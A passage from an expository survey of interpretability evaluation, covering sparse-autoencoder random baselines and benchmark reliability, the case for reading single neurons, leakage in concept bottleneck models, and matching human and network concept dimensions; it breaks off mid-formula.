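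An SAE's directions are hard to check because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activation vectors from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each vector. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time. Then they looked for the SAE direction closest to each true one, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 indicating a match. They also measured the explained variance:

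explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²).

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although their explained variance was about 0.67.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 vector in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance can be high here because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations. An SAE can therefore rebuild most vectors fairly well and still miss a rare feature completely, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

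The percentages probably don't apply to real models. Korznikov and colleagues point out that real features are correlated, which they expect to make recovery harder. But the artificial features interfere with one another much more, because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.1, five times as high as in Gemma-2-2B. TopK's success with equal frequencies also shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three methods' failure there was due to the methods themselves.

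### SAEs with random parts

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder can learn when to use each one.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random, so chance largely decides which inputs activate a feature. The SAE learns only thresholds and the decoder.
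- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The SAEs were trained on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each had 32 times as many features as the layer had dimensions. If the usual tests can distinguish SAEs that have learned real features, the ordinary SAEs should easily outscore the random baselines.

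The ordinary SAEs scored only slightly higher than the restricted ones on interpretability (0.90 against 0.87) and on probing (0.72 against 0.69), which measures how well a single feature can detect a concept such as the sentiment or language of a text. The restricted SAEs were slightly ahead on editing, with 0.73 against 0.72. The editing test swaps some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

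However, most of these near-ties come from the soft-frozen version, and the fully frozen ones did clearly worse on some tests:

| Version | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing score averages two tests, one of whether the intended fact changes and one of whether the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first, pass the second, and score about 0.5. The frozen decoder is therefore much closer to doing nothing than its score suggests.

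The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name implies. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, compared with about 0.02 by chance. Each feature can therefore move a long way towards a real one. Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because they had noticed that the directions in ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting points. They suspect that training mostly makes small adjustments to a large set of random directions, but they have not confirmed this.

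The probing results are harder to dismiss. With 225 active features, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. The test picks the best feature for each concept from more than 70,000, and with that many, some will fit by chance. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can also still learn when a feature should be active, and probing uses only that.

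### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Another way to test the scores is to train an ordinary SAE on a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activation vectors, and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they marked words in a text and asked a language model whether the described feature responded to them.

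In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were about the same for random and trained models. But when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, so the input no longer identified the word, the score fell to near chance.

This comparison suggests why the random models did so well. Random weights scramble a word's vector in a consistent way, so "zebra" still produces a recognisable pattern. An SAE can find that pattern, and "the word zebra" correctly describes the resulting feature, even though the feature comes from the text and not from anything the model learned.

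Heap and colleagues could still tell the models apart by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, most features continued to respond to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess models and one-layer language models in which trained models did score clearly better than random ones.

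### How reliable the benchmarks are

Because the gaps between ordinary and restricted SAEs are small, it matters how large a difference these tests can detect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, partly by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For two single runs to differ reliably, their scores must be about 3.9 standard deviations apart, which is 0.035 for probing with a single feature and 0.016 for interpretability. By this rough standard, the probing gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found could be noise, while the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real but small.

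Two of the tests failed outright. One deletes the features most closely tied to a concept and checks whether this harms a probe for that concept more than probes for related ones. The other deletes features tied to a misleading clue and checks whether a biased probe becomes less biased. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so they would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one.

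Chanin also compared four very similar SAEs, each trained three times from different starting points. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 measure how well an SAE rebuilds its input. In the test with known features, how well an SAE rebuilt its input was a poor guide to whether it had found those features. The most reliable alternative was a newer version of probing that uses 113 sets of labelled text instead of 5.

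A feature that is easy to describe may also be little use for controlling a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and used the SAEs' features for steering, adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation vectors as the model generates text. A language model judged whether the text expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

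Selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, interpretability was no longer related to steering performance. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer. These results suggest that steering depends on how the model uses a feature, while the interpretability score only tests a description of what activates it.

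### Weak tests or unreal features?

Strong evidence shows that the usual scores are too weak to validate an SAE. Tests with artificial data, restricted SAEs and untrained models all produced high scores where an evaluator should have expected low ones.

The evidence that SAE features aren't real is much weaker. Fully random directions reconstructed activation vectors less accurately and edited facts less well than learned ones, and trained models had more abstract features than random ones. SAEs have also found recognisable features that people had missed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that an SAE revealed curve detectors that researchers had not seen in single neurons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. Anthropic's interpretability team continued to develop the method in 2026, and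 the June edition of its *Circuits Updates* calls SAEs a valuable tool.

But a real feature is not necessarily the right unit for an explanation. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. An evaluator relying on a particular feature should retrain the SAE from another starting point to see whether the feature reappears, test the feature's description on both random and closely related text, and intervene on the feature, as with a CAV. For a whole SAE, the frozen versions provide the null baseline.

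### The case for reading single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations count as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are still unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the older view, calls the audit preliminary and says the numbers depend on what counts as a single job.

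The essay reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata thinks most apparently mixed neurons arise when a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1 to its design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

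In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from that model. The model is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard of interpretability or both.

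Other studies support the argument by testing what neurons do. Most of them test neurons in the MLP, which is one part of a language model's layer. Each MLP neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but this figure has the same weakness as the SAE scores because the comparison was with random text. In a more convincing test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the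 damage they considered repairable. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

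### Objections and consequences

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains that such disputes arise because researchers use several criteria for having one meaning, including responding to a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role, and a neuron can meet one but not another. The "John" neuron fails the first and arguably meets the second. A description such as "V shapes" may also omit something an evaluator needs to know, for example that the neuron still responds to cats.

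Nanda also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what each neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may have a different effect in combination. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found contrary evidence in AlexNet, an older image network, where explanations based on the main directions of variation were both more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. This may not conflict with the account given by Cammarata, who expects some older designs to have messier neurons.

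Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAE features, and used them to trace how a model produces an answer. One of the main reasons for preferring SAEs was that tracing through neurons would involve too many parts to follow. If the argument for neurons holds up, evaluators could study the model's own neurons without training an SAE. Their explanations would then not depend on an SAE's random initialization or omit what it fails to reconstruct.

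*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the two are separate ideas, so readable neurons would not rule out superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. Even if each neuron had only one meaning, their output vectors could not all be perpendicular, so the residual stream might still hold many more features than it has dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, where there are no MLP neurons to read.

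For some practical tasks, neurons work about as well as trained tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without any labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

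## Building concepts into a model and measuring leakage

Researchers use CAVs, sparse autoencoders and single neurons to look for concepts in a network that wasn't trained to represent them. The alternative is to train a network to predict the concepts first and compute its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea and showed that almost any neural network can be converted to work this way, as long as its training data has concept labels.

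### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor, g, turns a photograph x into one score per concept, such as 0.9 for "striped" and 0.1 for "spotted". The final predictor, f, computes the answer from these scores, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways:

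| Training | What the final predictor learns from | Typical x-ray error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The scores of a finished concept predictor | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | The scores of a concept predictor that is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises

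error in the answers + λ × error in the concepts,

where a larger λ gives more weight to the concepts. The bottleneck cost nothing in accuracy on the x-rays and a few percentage points on the birds.

The main attraction of a CBM is that a person can correct it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can set the bone spur score to zero, and the final predictor recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error in the x-ray grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

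With a CAV, an evaluator has to test whether the model uses the concept. In a CBM, the picture can only affect the answer through the concept scores, and if the final predictor is a weighted sum, anyone can calculate how much each score contributed. This seems to guarantee a faithful explanation, but it only guarantees that the answer depends on the number labelled "striped", not that the number represents stripes and nothing else.

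### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a CBM has to tell zebras from tigers, and its only concept is "striped". Both animals are striped, so the true concept is useless for the task, and the best possible accuracy is 50%. But the concept predictor gives a score between 0 and 1, and any score above 0.5 counts as "striped". If it gives every zebra 0.9 and every tiger 0.6, all its concept predictions are correct. The final predictor can then compute

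zebra score = 10 × (striped − 0.75),

which is 1.5 for zebras and −1.5 for tigers. The model identifies every animal correctly, and its explanation for each "zebra" is that the animal is striped.

This is leakage, because the score carries information about the species that the word "striped" does not. Leakage also makes corrections harmful. If a person sets a tiger's "striped" score to 1 to confirm that it has stripes, the zebra score becomes 2.5 and the prediction changes from "tiger" to "zebra".

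Koh and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their x-ray experiment. When they trained a joint model with a very low λ, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error.

### The early demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained x-ray models with only one concept each. For one of the ten signs, a predictor given the true value had a typical error of 0.80 grades. The independently trained CBM had about the same error (0.79), but the jointly trained one had an error of only 0.44, almost as low as with all ten signs (0.42). Its single concept score evidently carried much more information than the sign itself.

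Joint training rewards leakage directly, but leakage can also occur when the concept predictor is trained first, without reference to the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a CBM sequentially to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were always false and a model using only their true values could do no better than chance. The CBM was right 69% of the time. Its "is a 4" score still varied from picture to picture, and it followed the main direction of variation among the images, which by itself predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

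In another experiment, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no properties and was positive if at least two were true. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained CBM only two of the three as concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, while the CBM reached 0.999. Each of the CBM's two concept scores also predicted the missing property with an AUC of about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5.

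Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the final predictor receives it can reduce leakage but doesn't always prevent it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts had no relation to the label. Accuracy was high with graded scores and fell to near 50%, as it should, with rounded ones. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded scores can leak if there are enough of them, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 groups of pictures even if the questions are meaningless.

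Researchers also checked which parts of a picture the concept predictors responded to. In Margeloiu and colleagues' saliency maps, the "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, and the "leg colour" score did not depend on the leg, though they caution that saliency methods may not suit these models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that models could predict a bird's bill length when the bill was not visible, and that the eye often influenced concept scores.

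The bird labels probably contribute to the problem. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes, so a concept predictor can recognise a crow by its shape and correctly predict "black wings" without looking at the wings. The model would then be inferring the wing colour from the species, rather than the species from the wing colour as the explanation implies.

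### Measuring leakage by accuracy and by intervention

The simplest measure compares the model with the best that anyone could do using the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

If the best accuracy possible from the true concepts is 0.80 and the model reaches 0.90, the measured leakage is 0.10. A positive value is strong evidence of leakage, but zero is only weak evidence against it, because mistakes in the concepts may lower accuracy as much as leakage raises it. If the true concepts determine the label completely, as in the bird data, the best accuracy is 1 and the measure is always zero. The measure also doesn't apply to models that deliberately give the final predictor information besides the concepts.

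The intervention score can detect leakage even when the concepts are complete. To calculate it, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, train a new final predictor on the true concepts and measure its accuracy. They then subtract the accuracy of the model's own final predictor on the true concepts. In one comparison, two models of coloured 3D shapes both predicted every concept and label correctly, but their intervention scores were 0 and 0.67, so the second model failed badly when its concept scores were replaced with the true concepts.

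Parisini and colleagues treat such a failure as proof of leakage. A final predictor that relied only on what the concepts mean would do best with true values, and should then do as well as the fresh predictor. If it does much worse, it must have learned to use something else in the scores. A small gap is weaker evidence because, as Koh and colleagues point out, sequential and joint training expose the final predictor only to predicted scores, whose distribution differs from that of the true values.

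A good result does not rule out leakage. When the zebra–tiger model receives the true concepts, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but a fresh predictor couldn't exceed 50% either, so the intervention score is zero. In other models, accuracy may not fall at all. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and computes both from the picture. A correction selects the right vector, but any leaked information stays in it. Parisini and colleagues report that such models kept essentially the same accuracy on the bird task with up to 90% of the concepts removed, and that the ones that leak more may even respond better to corrections.

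### Measuring the leaked information

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, look for leakage in the concepts that should matter least:

1. Rank the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first concept, then the first two, and so on up to all k.
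3. Do the same with the model's concept scores.
4. At each step, subtract the first classifier's result from the second's, and count negative gaps as zero.
5. Divide the average gap by 1 minus the average result from true values, so that the maximum is 1.

Suppose there are three concepts. The true values give results of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.67, and the model's scores give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.17. Dividing this by 1 − 0.67 gives a leakage of 0.5. This method can miss information that a linear classifier cannot extract. It can also give a low leakage value to a model whose concept scores are so poor that they carry little information.

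Parisini and colleagues instead use mutual information, I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For concept i, with true value cᵢ and predicted score ĉᵢ, their concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label y. In the zebra–tiger example, with equal numbers of each animal, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. The score removes all of it and the true concept removes none, so the leakage is 1. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, does the same for pairs of concepts, and would detect a "striped" score that also reveals whether the animal has a mane.

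Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. This is reassuring but hard to interpret, since the intervention score misses some leakage. The concepts-task leakage measure treats concepts one at a time, so it can also miss information that appears only when several scores are combined. The subtraction used in the measure can also hide leakage if a score loses information it should carry while gaining information it shouldn't.

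Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by asking how much all the scores together reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. On artificial data, reducing the leakage generally lowered the estimates, but the results depended on the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the quantity being estimated.

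Parisini and colleagues also used their measures to find what causes leakage. Increasing λ reduced it, but never to zero. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear final predictor for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9, so a simple final predictor can make the concepts less trustworthy, even though it seems easier to understand.

Some newer designs try to limit leakage during training. Kalampalikis and colleagues let each concept influence only the classes that an expert considers relevant. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, 2026) penalise concept scores that carry more information about the picture than the task needs. This raised the accuracy of a jointly trained bird classifier from 70.8% to 72.7%, and they also report less leakage. The accuracy gain alone is not evidence of less leakage, because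 leakage also raises accuracy.

### When another model supplies the concept labels

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive, so many recent CBMs get their labels from a vision-language model, which has learned from both pictures and text. Debole and colleagues compared such labels with those of human annotators. On birds, 97% of the attributes that the best labeller, Grounding DINO, marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of the attributes that were there. On photographs of celebrities, the best labeller's figures were 69% and 67%. On computer-generated shapes, CLIP's were 32% and 30%. Grounding DINO found 64% of the shapes' attributes, but only 18% of those it marked as present were correct.

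They then trained CBMs on the labels. In the table, 1 is a perfect score for answers and concepts, and the last column gives Debole and colleagues' own leakage measure:

| Pictures | Source of concept labels | Answers | Concepts | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Human annotation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
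| Celebrities | Human annotation | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Celebrities | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Celebrities | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

With CLIP's labels, the shapes model got nearly all its answers right from concepts that were mostly wrong. Someone who checked only its answers would have no reason to doubt its explanations. The Grounding DINO model for shapes leaked very little, but only because its concept scores contained almost no useful information. On birds, the models with machine-made labels leaked less than the one with human labels (0.01 to 0.02 versus 0.10).

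These labellers are weak by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would presumably make fewer mistakes. But better labels would not solve the whole problem, because the models trained on human labels leaked too.

### The case for harmless leakage

A list of concepts rarely contains everything that matters for a task, so a CBM that uses only the listed concepts is usually less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. On this account, leakage is "benign" if it meets the conditions of sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the leaked part contains all the information about the label that the listed concepts lack. Localisation means that the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the model that changes when someone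 corrects that concept.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective called the full-intervention loss, the error in the answers after replacing every concept score with its true value. The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A hybrid CBM passed these 22 scores to the final predictor along with 500 other numbers that had no assigned meaning. Its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without the extra numbers. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well as the other model, and correcting them improved its answers.

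Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent CBMs trained from different starting points (4.5). Without the full-intervention loss, the overlap fell to 2.0. Corrections also had almost no effect on some leaky models trained without this loss, so the defence does not apply to leakage in general.

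The experiment shows that a model can leak a lot and still respond sensibly to corrections. It gives weaker evidence that the model's explanations are good, because five hundred small weights can add up to a large effect even if none is among the top five, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model with an incomplete concept list couldn't fully explain its predictions even without leakage. The second point seems mistaken if faithfulness is the standard. Although 22 concepts can't fully account for a bird's true species, a strict CBM's 22 scores fully account for its own prediction, even when it is wrong. The hybrid gives up that property for accuracy. This may well be a good trade for someone who mainly wants correct answers, but not for someone who needs to know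 everything an answer was based on.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

The full-intervention loss trains a model for the case where a person corrects every concept, but a busy radiologist will probably correct only one or two. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the paper refines the earlier proposal more than it attacks it.

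They first prove that the two conditions for benign leakage do not make corrections safe. For any given increase in error, there is a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, but whose error rises by more than that when a person corrects its concepts. The conditions describe what information the model holds and where, but not how the final predictor reacts when only part of its input changes.

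For example, suppose a concept predictor often misses bone spurs in blurred x-rays, and the model has learned to use the extra numbers to add what a missed spur would have contributed to the grade. The grade is right until a radiologist marks the spur. The model then counts the spur twice, and the grade is too high.

Correcting only some concepts can make a model's prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose bone spurs and a narrowed joint each add one grade, and the patient has only the spurs. If the model misses the spurs and wrongly detects narrowing, its grade of 1 is still correct. Correcting only the spurs raises the grade to 2, and correcting the narrowing as well brings it back to 1. A harmful partial correction therefore doesn't prove leakage, whereas a clear failure after full correction does.

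Verghese and colleagues tested how common such harm is, again with hybrid CBMs. On artificial data with five listed concepts, they corrected the concepts in all 120 possible orders. Without special training, 84% of the orders at some point raised the average error above its level before the first correction. The share tended to be larger when the label depended more on unlisted concepts.

For the bird photographs, they drew up 80 different lists of 50 concepts, trained three models on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The full-intervention loss made complete correction safe on average, but 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful intermediate point. They then added a second term, the monotonic loss, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases the error:

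monotonic loss = average of max(0, error after the correction − error before it).

This lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst-case harm by 93%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions.

The 91.2% figure counts any increase in error, however slight, so it can make the harm seem worse than it was. With the full-intervention loss alone, the worst increase along the way averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that complete correction did in models trained without either loss (0.0198). All the bird models also had the extra numbers, so the experiment cannot separate the harm caused by leakage from the harm caused by mistakes that had cancelled out.

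Verghese and colleagues also corrected concepts in random order, whereas a radiologist would start with the signs that seem most important or most obviously wrong. Before relying on corrections, an evaluator should ask the model's intended users which concepts they would check first, then measure how often correcting one, two or three of those concepts makes the model's answer worse.

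## Comparing human and model concepts one by one

A CBM gets its list of concepts from people. An ordinary network learns its latent space without such a list, so an evaluator may want to know which human concepts appear there. The evaluator can't tell this from a similarity score, because quite different concepts can produce the same score.

Suppose people judge how similar two things are by whether they match on two properties, being an animal and being striped, and give each property equal weight. Two things also match on a property if both lack it, so two blankets match on not being animals. Network A represents only the animals and network B only the stripes. The table gives the similarity of each pair, with 1 for high and 0 for low:

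| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, horse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra, striped blanket | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra, plain blanket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse, striped blanket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse, plain blanket | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Striped blanket, plain blanket | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks have a correlation of 0.5 with people, but their correlation with each other is −0.5. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to compare the concepts separately:

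1. Show both systems the same items.
2. Split each system's representation into dimensions, so that every item has an amount of each. One way is to find a table W with no negative entries for which WWᵀ is close to the similarity table. Each column of W is then a dimension.
3. Correlate every dimension of one system with every dimension of the other across the items, and pair the best matches. A one-to-one pairing uses each dimension once. If repeats are allowed, a network's "food" dimension can match both "dessert" and "vegetable".
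4. Compare each pair's score with the score after shuffling the items, and with the score that two runs of the same method reach on a single system.
5. Look at the items on which a matched pair disagrees.

Splitting the representation into dimensions first also makes weak concepts easier to detect. In *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) built noisy similarity tables from known properties. When they tested each property against its matching dimension, they detected it at noise levels where RSA missed it. RSA compares each property with the whole table, which also reflects all the other properties, so it did worst on properties that accounted for little of the variance.

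### A network as a participant in the odd-one-out task

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) made this comparison between people and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They treated the network as another participant. For each set of three pictures, they found the two whose activation vectors in the network's second-to-last layer had the largest inner product, and counted the third as the network's odd one out. They collected 20 million such choices about 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects.

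They then fitted non-negative dimensions to these choices and, separately, to the 4.7 million human choices. They started each fit with 150 dimensions and dropped those that applied to hardly any objects. This left 70 for the network and 68 for people, close to the 66 from the earlier human fit.

Twelve participants named the network's dimensions after seeing pictures with large and then decreasing amounts of each. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people and which from the network, rated each as semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "round" or "green"), mixed or unclear. They agreed on 82% of the ratings, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16. Four other networks also leaned towards visual and mixed dimensions, though CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, did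 so less.

Most of the network's dimensions looked interpretable, and three further tests seemed to confirm their names. Heat maps highlighted the parts of a picture that fitted the name. Pictures generated to score as high as possible on a dimension showed the named property. Changing a picture's colour, shape or background mostly raised or lowered its scores on the expected dimensions.

The results were weaker when the network was compared directly with people. The human and network similarity tables had an overall correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. The human "animal" dimension was high for animals in general, but the matching network dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and some natural objects. The network's "string" dimension also included thin, curvy things that were not string.

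The naming procedure could not reveal these errors because the pictures with the highest values did show animals and string. Mahner and colleagues found the errors by looking for pictures with a high value on one dimension of a pair and a low value on the other. An evaluator should do the same for any feature or CAV that has a human name, since the highest-scoring examples are the most likely to look right.

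People and the network could also make the same choice for different reasons. For 10 million triplets, the researchers removed one dimension at a time and recorded which removal changed the predicted choice most. People's choices depended mainly on semantic dimensions, while the network's depended mainly on visual and mixed ones, even in many cases where both picked the same object.

The visual bias may not extend to newer kinds of model. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment that derived 66 dimensions from the odd-one-out choices of each of two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. These dimensions were easy to interpret and agreed strongly with the human ones. But ChatGPT-3.5 works only with text, so its dimensions could be expected to resemble the meanings of words. The experiment also used the models' answers, whereas Mahner and colleagues derived VGG-16's choices from its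 activation vectors.

### Dimensions that recur across 162 vision models

A dimension that appears in many different networks is less likely to be an accident of one network's training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* looked for such dimensions in 162 models, using 12 pictures of each THINGS object. The researchers split each model's similarity table into 50 dimensions, which gave 8,100 in total, and matched every model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. The universality of dimension k is

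average over the other models of cos²(wₖ, w′),

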